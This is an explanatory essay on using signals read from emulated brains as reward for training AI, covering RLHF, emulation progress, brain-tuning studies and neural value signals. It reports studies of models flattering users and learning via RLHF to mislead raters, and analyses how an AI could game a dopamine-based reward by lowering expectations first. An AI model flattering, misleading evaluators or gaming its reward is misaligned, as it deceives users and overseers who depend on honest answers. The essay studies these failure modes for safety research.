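# Training AI on value and reward signals read from emulated brains

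## The proposal and what it assumes

A whole brain emulation (or emulation) is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, engineers could record everything that happened inside the emulation and use the record to teach other AI systems what the emulated person values.

Suppose an emulated woman reads an AI's answer to someone who has asked whether to tell a dying father the truth about his illness. In ordinary training, she would rate the answer, perhaps four out of seven, and the system would use that rating to train the AI. Under the proposal, the system instead records activity in her valuation circuits (the parts of the brain that register how good or bad something is for her) while she reads, converts the recording into a number, and adjusts the AI so that later answers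 raise that number. The hope is that this activity isn't shaped by politeness, boredom, or a guess at what the people running the study want, as her rating might be.

The AI in this story is a designed AI, one that engineers built and trained rather than copied from a brain. The number is its reward signal, the quantity that training pushes a learning system to maximize. The woman's mark out of seven would have been a stated judgment, an evaluation that a person deliberately expresses as a rating, a choice or a written comment.

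### Where a brain signal would enter training

Companies already train AI on people's evaluations. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first learns statistical regularities from a vast body of data, then is trained on selected examples of the work its makers want, and then goes through preference tuning, typically by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

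In RLHF, people compare answers and pick the better one. They cannot judge every answer that comes up in training, so engineers fit a reward model, a learned program that predicts the reward an evaluator would give to an output the evaluator has not seen. The common version gives each answer $x$ a score $r(x)$ and adjusts the scores until this formula fits the choices people made:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

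If two answers have equal scores, the evaluator should be equally likely to pick either one. If $x$ leads by two points, the evaluator should pick it about 88% of the time. Once the reward model is trained, the human evaluators are no longer needed. The AI writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

By 2026, human ratings are one of several parts of AI training. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large datasets and then trained it substantially further towards the values in a written constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out those values at length. Laboratories also reward models for work that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. A brain signal would add little for such work. It would matter for answers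 like the one about the dying father, which no program can check and where a written principle leaves much to judgment.

### The chain from values to behaviour

The proposal runs along a chain:

values → brain signal → decoder → reward model → AI behaviour

Every arrow is an assumption.

- The woman's values have to show up, while she reads, in activity that somebody can record. Whatever activity the engineers choose is a neural proxy, a measured brain signal that stands in for what a person values.
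- A decoder, which is a program that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate such as "satisfied" or "not satisfied", has to read that activity correctly.
- The reward model has to predict the decoder's estimate for answers that she never read.
- The AI has to earn its high scores by writing answers she would value. It could also earn them by stumbling on answers that the reward model overrates.

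In symbols, let $v(x)$ be how good an answer is by her values, $s(x)$ the brain activity it produces in her, and $d$ the decoder. The reward model learns

$$r(x) \approx d(s(x))$$

and the AI trains on $r$. Her values, $v$, appear nowhere in that formula. They come in only through the belief that $d(s(x))$ rises and falls with $v(x)$. This is why an error early in the chain is worse than it looks: an excellent decoder of the wrong activity gives an excellent record of the wrong thing. If the chosen circuits happen to respond to flattery, better recording will produce a better flatterer.

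### What an emulation would offer that a scanner does not

A living volunteer in a brain scanner could take the woman's place, and most of the relevant experiments use biological brains. But scanners capture little of the brain's activity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and EEG, which picks up voltages at the scalp, cannot resolve individual neurons or single spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal). Donoso writes $B(t)$ for a person's brain activity over time and $B^*(t)$ for the portion that imaging captures. For an emulation the two would be the same, at least down to the level of detail its builders chose to model. Reading the emulation's activity would also add no sensor noise, because it would not require a sensor. Any randomness included in the emulation would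 remain, though an engineer could replay the same random numbers.

Engineers could save snapshots of an emulation's state and run it again from any of them. A volunteer who reads answer A and then answer B is a little more tired when she reaches B, and still has A in mind. Two runs of the emulated woman could start from the same snapshot, one with each answer, and neither would know of the other. Engineers could repeat this a thousand times with small changes of wording. They could also silence a group of neurons, run the same minute again, and see whether her judgment changes, which would help to separate activity that contributes to an evaluation from activity that merely accompanies it. Neuroscientists do something like this in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, but they cannot return the animal to an earlier state.

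All of this follows from the definition of an emulation, and nobody has demonstrated any of it on a person. The proposal also needs a way to identify values in the recording, which an emulation doesn't provide. A complete record of an emulated brain would be an enormous table of voltages and chemical concentrations, none of them labeled as values. Somebody would still have to work out which patterns amount to approval and which to relief, hunger or the pleasure of hearing one's own opinion repeated. The obvious way to find out is to ask the person, so the proposal would again rely on stated judgments, this time as labels for the decoder. An emulation would make the recording nearly perfect and provide better tools for testing interpretations of it, but those interpretations would have to come from another source.

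### How far emulation has come by late 2026

Much depends on what counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

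The distinction matters even more for reward. A program that only reproduced the woman's marks out of seven might contain nothing that corresponds to her valuation circuits, and inspecting its internals would add no information beyond the marks.

By the stricter standard, nobody has emulated a fly, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, typically too slowly to follow the neurons' firing. Maps of the wiring, called connectomes, are further along, and complete ones exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same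 size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 neurons out of the roughly 16,000 cells in it.

Most of the excitement has been about the fly. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how the simplest fly-brain model works, which Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Every neuron in the model is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they cross a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses on the wiring map, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, times a single constant that the team found by trial and error. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it produced the fly's feeding response, which is surprising for such a simple model. Mineault notes that a wiring map omits a great deal, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties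 of each neuron.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a version of this model, with about 140,000 neurons, steering a virtual fly body towards food. Within days people were talking about an "uploaded" fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more modest. A handful of the fly's thousand or so descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, are used to control the virtual body, while separate controllers that learned to imitate real flies produce the walking. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body can make almost any input look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. It wants people to judge emulations by whether their internal activity matches the living animal's. The same standard should apply to any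 plan to read rewards from an emulated brain, since those rewards would be read from its internal activity.

A map of the male fly's whole central nervous system was released later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the count at over 166,000 neurons. The release set off another round of demonstrations, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some of them, a flexible program added on top of the connectome did the learning.

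A more specific problem for reading values is that, as Eon Systems concedes, its emulated fly largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change. Eon gives hunger, satiety and arousal as examples of what reshapes a real fly's responses, and these make sugar worth more at one moment than at another. Zanichelli and colleagues report the same gap across the field, where models still mostly omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that includes dopamine. An emulation that reproduced a person's wiring but omitted neuromodulation might lack the signal that the proposal sets out to read.

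Much of the other news about "digital twins" of brains concerns prediction. The model in Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and reproduces more than two dozen earlier experiments. Carboncopies Foundation points out that it describes a typical circuit rather than that of any particular fly. Bauer and Clopath (2026), in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, did the reverse, reconstructing films from the neural activity of mice.

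IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) describes an experiment in which the San Francisco start-up Exin connected a living mouse to an AI agent for three nights. The agent chose images and sounds, predicted the mouse's reaction, ran the trial, and corrected its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. Exin's chief executive said that the agent's predictions improved every night, but that single responses and unfamiliar stimuli remained hard to predict.

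Human projects of this kind are under way too. Stanford University plans to train a model on some 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model might become very good at predicting what a scanner would show, and could well make a useful decoder, but it would not be any of those people. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers a published exchange on that question between Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton.

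*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons could be feasible in about a decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human one is "likely a few decades away". AI has already helped cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, and it may bring these dates forward. But the main shortage is experimental data, much of which has to come from living tissue and can be collected only as fast as laboratory experiments allow.

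### Who has proposed what

People have linked emulation to AI safety for years, mostly in the hope that an emulation could itself be the trustworthy AI, because it starts out as a person. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that backs early-stage technology, has held workshops on the subject. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, chaired the 2023 meeting, which covered timelines, risks and the approaches most worth speeding up. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, summarises the next one, where about sixty researchers, founders and funders met in Berkeley in May 2024. They worried that general AI might arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe, and hoped that emulations or brain–computer interfaces could arrive soon enough to help. Using an emulation to measure human values is a separate idea. *Will whole brain emulation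 matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, mentions emulations as a possible "ground-truth" for human values but sets this aside as a longer-term question.

The idea of training on brain signals comes from other sources. *WBE and DRL*, an essay from about 2018 on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that brain activations could serve as the reward, especially for things people find hard to label, such as moral judgments or feelings of fairness. Gwern offered this as an alternative to emulation, which the essay describes as perhaps the least efficient way to build general AI. Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would add neuroimaging data to preference tuning. The NeuroAI roadmap, a 2024 survey by Mineault and colleagues of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, includes fine-tuning AI systems on brain data. June Ku's formal construction infers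 a person's values from a complete model of their brain.

Only Ku's starts from a complete brain model. The others concern biological brains and existing instruments for recording them, and some of their evidence applies to emulations better than the rest. An emulation might do better where a scanner experiment failed because the signal was faint or the volunteer moved her head, but even a perfect recording would fail if the brain activity had little to do with what the volunteer valued.

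## When a brain recording tells more than asking

Recording the emulated woman's brain is worthwhile only if her rating out of seven is incomplete or wrong. Researchers have measured errors in ratings, but a recording would not correct all of them.

### What goes wrong with ratings

People reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who dealt with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated its answers as better. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which had weakened the signal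 that kept flattery in check.

Raters also miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

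The third fault is compression. The woman might think the answer about the dying father is kind, a little cowardly and too long, and give it a four. Someone who felt nothing might also give it a four. A rating out of seven carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits of information, and a choice between two answers carries at most one bit.

A recording has the best chance of helping with compression, where a rating reduces several reactions to one mark, since kindness and cowardice may well produce different brain activity even when they average out to the same mark. It has almost no chance of helping with missed errors, because if a rater hasn't noticed a bug in a program, her valuation circuits presumably haven't responded to it either. With flattery, a recording could make matters worse, since those circuits would probably register the pleasure of being flattered, whereas a person filling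 in a rating has a moment to reflect that the praise was excessive.

### When brain data are worth collecting

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that brain data would be worth collecting either when behaviour cannot supply the information or when a recording supplies it at a lower cost per bit.

Their examples of information that behaviour supplies badly are moral judgments and complex emotions, skills that people can't explain (such as avoiding an accident while driving), and hidden states such as malice or insincere agreement, where the goal is to measure the mismatch with behaviour. They also hope that recordings would capture how a person reached a decision, because a model that learns only from decisions can copy them by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations.

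A little information theory makes the requirement exact. Let $V$ be how good an answer is by the woman's values, $J$ her stated judgment and $S$ the recording. Then

$$I(V; J, S) = I(V; J) + I(V; S \mid J)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The left side is everything that the rating and the recording together reveal about her values. The last term is what the recording adds for somebody who already has the rating. If that term is zero, a recording can still be useful as a cheap substitute for asking, but it can't correct anything she says.

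Mineault and colleagues start from estimates of how fast people convey information by ordinary means. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages, while another estimate puts the limit for a wide range of overt behaviour at about 10. They use 10 bits per second as the benchmark for brain recordings and collect the best recording rates they could find, nearly all from experiments on people. Some of these rates are below.

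| Method | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 8.69 to 13.33 |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Text decoding | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Identifying a viewed image | 3.24 |
| EEG | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movements (in monkeys) | 0.087 |
| fNIRS | Telling three mental states apart | 0.078 |

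The last method, fNIRS, shines near-infrared light through the skull to track blood oxygen. Its figure comes from a 2018 experiment that combined fNIRS with EEG, so the figure doesn't measure fNIRS alone.

By this standard fMRI comes within a factor of two of behaviour, but it needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet. Mineault and colleagues therefore favour functional ultrasound and electrodes, either implanted in the brain or placed on its surface, for collecting data at scale. The ultrasound result is poor, but it came from a very small volume of monkey brain.

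### What a bit rate leaves out

These rates depend on how many alternatives a decoder can tell apart, how often it is right, and how quickly it works, but not on what the alternatives are. In the table's top entry, the person looks at one of several targets that flicker at different speeds. The visual cortex follows the flicker, so the decoder can work out which target it was. This yields nearly 17 bits per second, all of them about where the person is looking. Mineault and colleagues themselves discount such results for training AI.

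Suppose instead that a decoder labels the woman "satisfied" or "not satisfied" after each answer, that both are equally common, and that it is right 80% of the time whichever is true. It then yields

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

per answer. If she reads one answer a minute, that is about 0.005 bits per second, some 1,500 times below the rate for decoding text with fMRI. Her mark out of seven could carry ten times as much, although a careless mark carries less. So a scanner's headline rate tells an engineer rather little about how fast it would deliver information about values, and the mark is a tougher competitor than it looks.

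A system can also get a high decoding score while using very little information from the brain. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes fMRIFlamingo, a system that feeds fMRI recordings into a language model to reconstruct what a person heard or read. In one test, it had to pick the correct next word out of 100 candidates, and it appeared to pass. But it did slightly better when the researchers removed the brain data, because the language model had been guessing from its knowledge of English.

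A decoder of values could mislead its makers in the same way. Most people dislike cruel answers, so a program that sees the answer can predict the woman's disapproval without using her brain recording, as an ordinary reward model already does. Any claim to have read her values needs the same control, with the recording removed or replaced with someone else's.

### The attempt to train on moral decisions

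Moral judgment seems an obvious place to look for information that ratings leave out. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used fMRI data from an earlier experiment in which volunteers read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each from 1 to 4. They fine-tuned four small language models, the largest with 864 million parameters, on a moral-judgment test called ETHICS, on the brain data, or on both. Training on the brain data meant predicting activity in 1,024 brain regions from each scenario's text.

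The scans made no reliable difference. One model, RoBERTa-large, averaged 80.6% on the main ETHICS test with the brain data and 79.0% without it, but scores varied too much between runs for the gap to be meaningful, and the best single run didn't use the brain data. The models also didn't become more brain-like. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity went from 0.271 to 0.273 in the largest model and fell from 0.173 to 0.156 in RoBERTa-large. Regions involved in moral reasoning did no better than visual regions, which the team had included as a control.

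Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, which is plausible, and models of this size are tiny by 2026 standards. But the design has a limitation that more data would not remove. ETHICS scores a model against moral judgments that people have stated. If the scans had contained something about the volunteers' values that their statements left out, a model that learned it would not have scored higher, and might have scored lower. The experiment could therefore have shown that brain data are a good substitute for ratings, but it could hardly have shown that brain data can correct ratings.

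### What brain-tuning has added

Results are better for language. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. When tested on other tasks, the models had improved at recognising speech, identifying words and working out the intent of spoken commands. Training on scrambled brain data did not produce these gains, so the match between story and response mattered.

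Disappointingly for anyone hoping to read values this way, recognising emotion in a voice was the one task that brain-tuning did not consistently improve. Performance rose slightly in one family of models and fell slightly in the other two. The recordings came from hearing and language regions, though, so this result is weak evidence about what valuation circuits might offer. It is also unclear whether brain recordings are worth their cost. When the team trained a speech model on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, it did slightly better than the brain-tuned model on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. The benefit of brain-tuning also shrank as the models grew.

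In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) later made the method more efficient by training a model on brain recordings from three people at once. Their model needed about a fifth as much fMRI data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model had. With all the data, its predictions improved by up to 50%. On language tasks, though, it only caught up with a model tuned on Llama 2 without brain recordings.

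Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, used information closer to what a reward would need. They trained a video model on recordings from the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region that helps people interpret one another, made while six people watched the sitcom *Friends*. The model got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with every *Friends* clip removed from the test, but no better at judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that approval read in one setting will carry over to another.

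Other studies test whether the content of the brain data matters. Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) trained language models on brain data from people reading stories in English and Chinese, in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*. The models improved even in languages the readers didn't know well, and the researchers credit bilingual brain data specifically. Xiao, Du and Lin, in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, report that fMRI signals recorded during deductive reasoning can directly improve language models, which extends the approach beyond listening and reading.

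*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) reports the most careful test of cause and effect. The researchers trained some models to get worse at predicting brain activity while keeping their ability to predict text, and compared them with controls trained the same way on shuffled scans. Across more than 200 language tests, the models trained to predict brain activity worse generally scored below the controls. Models trained to predict it better beat the controls in every setting. They also beat the original model, which had not been fine-tuned, in most settings but lost to it in some.

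So a model can learn something about language from brain activity, and sometimes about social cues. None of these studies tested whether a recording reveals a preference that the person had failed to express, and none used brain activity as a reward, though a few small EEG and fNIRS experiments have.

### How emulation changes the price

With a living volunteer, scanning is expensive and asking is cheap. In an emulation, however, someone has to pay for the computation that runs the woman's brain while she reads, whether or not anyone records it. Copying out the activity of a few chosen circuits adds almost nothing to that cost.

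Recording everything would still take a lot of storage. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and storing one bit for each of them every millisecond would fill about 11 terabytes per emulated second. That rate is nearly nine trillion times the 10 bits per second of overt behaviour, so comparing raw bit rates is no longer useful. Almost none of those bits would concern the answer she is reading.

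Asking an emulated person for her judgment takes more compute than recording her first reaction, because she has to keep running while she thinks and talks. Suppose she reads an answer in one minute and then discusses it for an hour. Engineers could record 61 first reactions in the same running time. A sensible project would probably use both methods. It could record her first minute with every answer, interview her at length about a small sample, and train a decoder to predict from the first minute what she would conclude after the hour. The decoder could then estimate her considered judgment of the answers she never discussed.

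### Asking her or reading her

There is a strong case for simply asking a well-informed emulation. Many of the problems with ratings arise because people have only a few minutes, a fixed scale, and too little knowledge of the subject. An emulated woman could spend a week considering the dying father, read what doctors and bereaved families have written, and explain that she would tell him the truth unless he had made it clear that he didn't want to hear it. No known method of reading a brain would recover that exception from her first minute with the answer.

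Engineers could also check her consistency in ways that are impossible with a survey. They could start a hundred runs from one snapshot, reverse the order of the options in half of them, and see how often her verdict changed. If it changed often, they would know not to rely on it. The result is much closer to reflective approval, the judgment a person reaches after considering the matter, than her first reaction is.

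Even prolonged questioning can miss things that a person won't or can't report. An emulation has unusual reasons to be guarded, since the people asking the questions also decide whether it keeps running. People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces, then were secretly handed the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. They missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A week of reflection might only make such explanations more convincing.

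This is a good reason to distrust reports, but not yet a reason to trust the recording. Suppose the woman says she approves and the decoder labels her "not satisfied". If the engineers trained the decoder on her statements, they would normally count the disagreement as a decoding error. To trust the decoder over her statement, they would need to have trained it on topics where she had no reason to hide anything, such as her tastes in food. They would also need evidence that disapproval looks the same in her brain when the subject is a dying man. Nobody has that evidence for moral judgments, and the failure to carry over from sitcoms to YouTube is a slight reason not to assume it.

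A disagreement between the recording and her rating is less risky if the engineers use it to prompt further questions. They could show her the discrepancy and ask what bothered her. They could also count how often the early recording predicted a change of mind that her early rating did not. This would estimate $I(V; S \mid J)$, with her later judgment as a proxy for $V$. Researchers could try a crude version now by having volunteers rate an answer in a scanner and rate it again a month later. A positive result would be the first real evidence that a recording can correct a rating. The method would still not count anything the recording detected that she never came to admit, and reading her brain would matter most in those cases.

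## Choosing which brain signal to read

So far, "valuation circuits" has meant whatever activity in the woman's brain the engineers choose to record. Neuroscience offers at least five candidates: dopamine neuron firing, value signals at the front of the brain, affect (how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels), the brain's response to mistakes, and reflective approval. A blunt answer about the dying father might surprise the woman, hurt her and win her approval within a few minutes, so engineers who read different signals could train the AI in different directions.

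### Dopamine and surprise

The best-developed theory of a reward signal is about dopamine neurons. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a light came on, for a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst after the light instead of after the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

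So the neurons weren't simply responding to juice. Their firing matched the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here $r$ is the current reward, and $V$ is the total reward the animal expects from its situation onwards, not a measure of anybody's values. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

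The last term is a problem for training an AI on $\delta$. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the outcome is final, so that $V(\text{next}) = 0$. If the woman gets an excellent result, worth 0.9, that she fully expected, then $\delta = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0$. If she gets a mediocre one, worth 0.5, when she expected only 0.1, then $\delta = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. The raw dopamine signal is therefore higher for the mediocre surprise than for the excellent result. An AI trained on it would learn to beat expectations, which it could do easily by lowering them first.

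Engineers who also knew her expectations could recover the reward by rearranging the formula:

$$r = \delta - \gamma V(\text{next}) + V(\text{now})$$

This gives $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ for the excellent result and $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ for the mediocre one, which is the right order. But they would have to find $V$ somewhere else in the recording, and neuroscientists disagree about how the brain represents value.

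An emulation offers a way round this. Engineers could run the woman from one snapshot with each answer and add up $\delta$ over the whole reading. With $\gamma = 1$, every expectation along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum \delta = \sum r + V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start})$$

Both runs share the same $V(\text{start})$, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If both outcomes are final, the excellent one now scores higher, because the sum includes the burst from earlier, when she first learned that something good was coming. This result is only arithmetic, and nobody has tried the method on a brain.

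It also leaves an AI some ways to cheat. Reading about a dying father isn't a final outcome like a drop of juice, so $V(\text{end})$ stays in the sum, and an answer could raise $V(\text{end})$ by making promises. Disappointments are also hard to measure because firing can't fall below zero. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that this gives dips a narrower range than bursts, so measuring dips properly means taking their duration into account. Suppose a gloomy opening lowers her expectations by 0.6 but registers as a dip of only 0.3, and a cheerful ending then restores them with a burst of 0.6. The answer earns 0.3 even though her expectations end where they started.

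All of this assumes that dopamine neurons follow the formula. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the resemblance among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list exceptions. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in the original recordings behaved this way, and many studied since do not. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area, ramps up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, so anyone using the formula to recover $r$ could mistake a change in the type of juice for a change in how good it is. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it.

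### Value signals and the common currency

Many neuroeconomists think that the brain compares different kinds of goods, such as an ice cream and a magazine, by converting their values to a single scale, called a common currency. *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* reports the key experiment, in which volunteers in an fMRI scanner made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose and fell with the value each volunteer placed on all three. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis that points to the same region.

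This looks ideal for the proposal. If one patch of cortex represents the value of snacks and gambles on the same scale, perhaps it does the same for an AI's answers, and engineers could use its activity as the reward. An AI trained on this signal would learn to write whatever the woman would pick at the moment of choosing.

However, two goods can activate the same area without being valued in a common currency. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an experiment in which a taste and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range in the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring region just above the eyes. The review concludes that rewards share a scale but stay distinct, because an animal has to know which reward it is pursuing in order to get it.

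Attention is another possible explanation. Two teams learned activity patterns in the vmPFC from one kind of good and used them to predict the value of another kind, which is better evidence than overlap. But *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* notes that both teams used only rewards, and bigger rewards also grab more attention. Insults grab attention too, so if the signal turned out to be partly salience, an AI trained on it would learn to grab the woman's attention whether or not she approved.

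In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally computes values at all. In the recordings that first identified value-coding neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the response to a middling option was weak when the alternative was better and strong when it was worse, which looks more like a preference than a value. They propose a stricter test of whether two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

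In one experiment, people learned to choose between two options in each of several pairs. Some pairs brought gains and others brought losses. The experimenters then offered them the worse option from a gain pair against the better option from a loss pair, and people tended to choose the option from the loss pair. This makes no sense if they had stored the value of each option, but it's what one would expect if they had learned only which option to choose and which to avoid within each pair.

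A reward model gives each answer a single score. If the woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit her choices. Hayden and Niv point out that simple rules of thumb can produce stable loops of this kind. If the brain signal also depends on which answers are being compared, recording it would reproduce the loop.

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that there is no universal scale. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates, one with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, the other with 40 and 7. In their view, nothing makes 22 points of citations worth more or less than 3 points of teaching until somebody decides what the choice is for. Similarly, the woman may have no way to weigh honesty against kindness to a dying man, at least until she has to work one out.

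The evidence is mixed on whether these regions drive choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally link values in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices, whereas *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that switching off the medial part made no difference. Even Hayden and Niv acknowledge that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. There is good evidence that these regions carry information about what someone will choose, but not that they give every possible answer a fixed place on one scale.

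### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect signal of choice would have a drawback, because people choose things they don't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions. They lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall the experiments that changed their minds about dopamine, which they had assumed was the brain's pleasure chemical. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two major reward areas never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But the rats still showed normal liking when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without liking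 it more.

In people, too, wanting a reward can be separate from liking it. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want a food or drug but not how much they say they like it, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for saline or another for a very low dose of cocaine. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

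An AI trained on signals of wanting might therefore learn to write answers that made the woman ask for another, whether or not she enjoyed them. Rats will press a bar again and again to electrically stimulate the brain pathways involved in wanting. The risk applies to any plan that uses dopamine as reward, since the neurons that appear to signal prediction errors also seem to drive wanting.

Liking is harder to locate. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected three drugs into a small area at the base of the rat brain. All three increased the rats' liking for sugar water when injected into the front inner part, but none did in the front outer part, where one increased disgust. Researchers could distinguish areas this small far more easily in an emulation than with a scanner.

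But the drugs produced liking expressions only once the rats tasted sugar water. The hotspot seems to amplify pleasure that comes from elsewhere, so its activity alone wouldn't show how pleased an animal was. These findings are also about sweet tastes in rats, and nobody knows whether the satisfaction of reading a wise answer depends on the same few hotspots.

### Feeling good and choosing well

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues for affect as the main target. Preferences inferred from choices include compulsions that people would rather not have, and Sotala thinks the values that matter most to us involve liking. He tentatively suggests that human values are concepts that have acquired a positive or negative feeling through association with past rewards.

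On that account, engineers would need to know how the woman feels about honesty, which is different from how she feels while reading an honest answer about a dying man. The answer might make her feel awful, and her feelings in that moment would also reflect anything else bothering her, such as an aching back. An AI trained to improve her momentary feelings would learn to comfort her, and might well advise saying nothing to the father.

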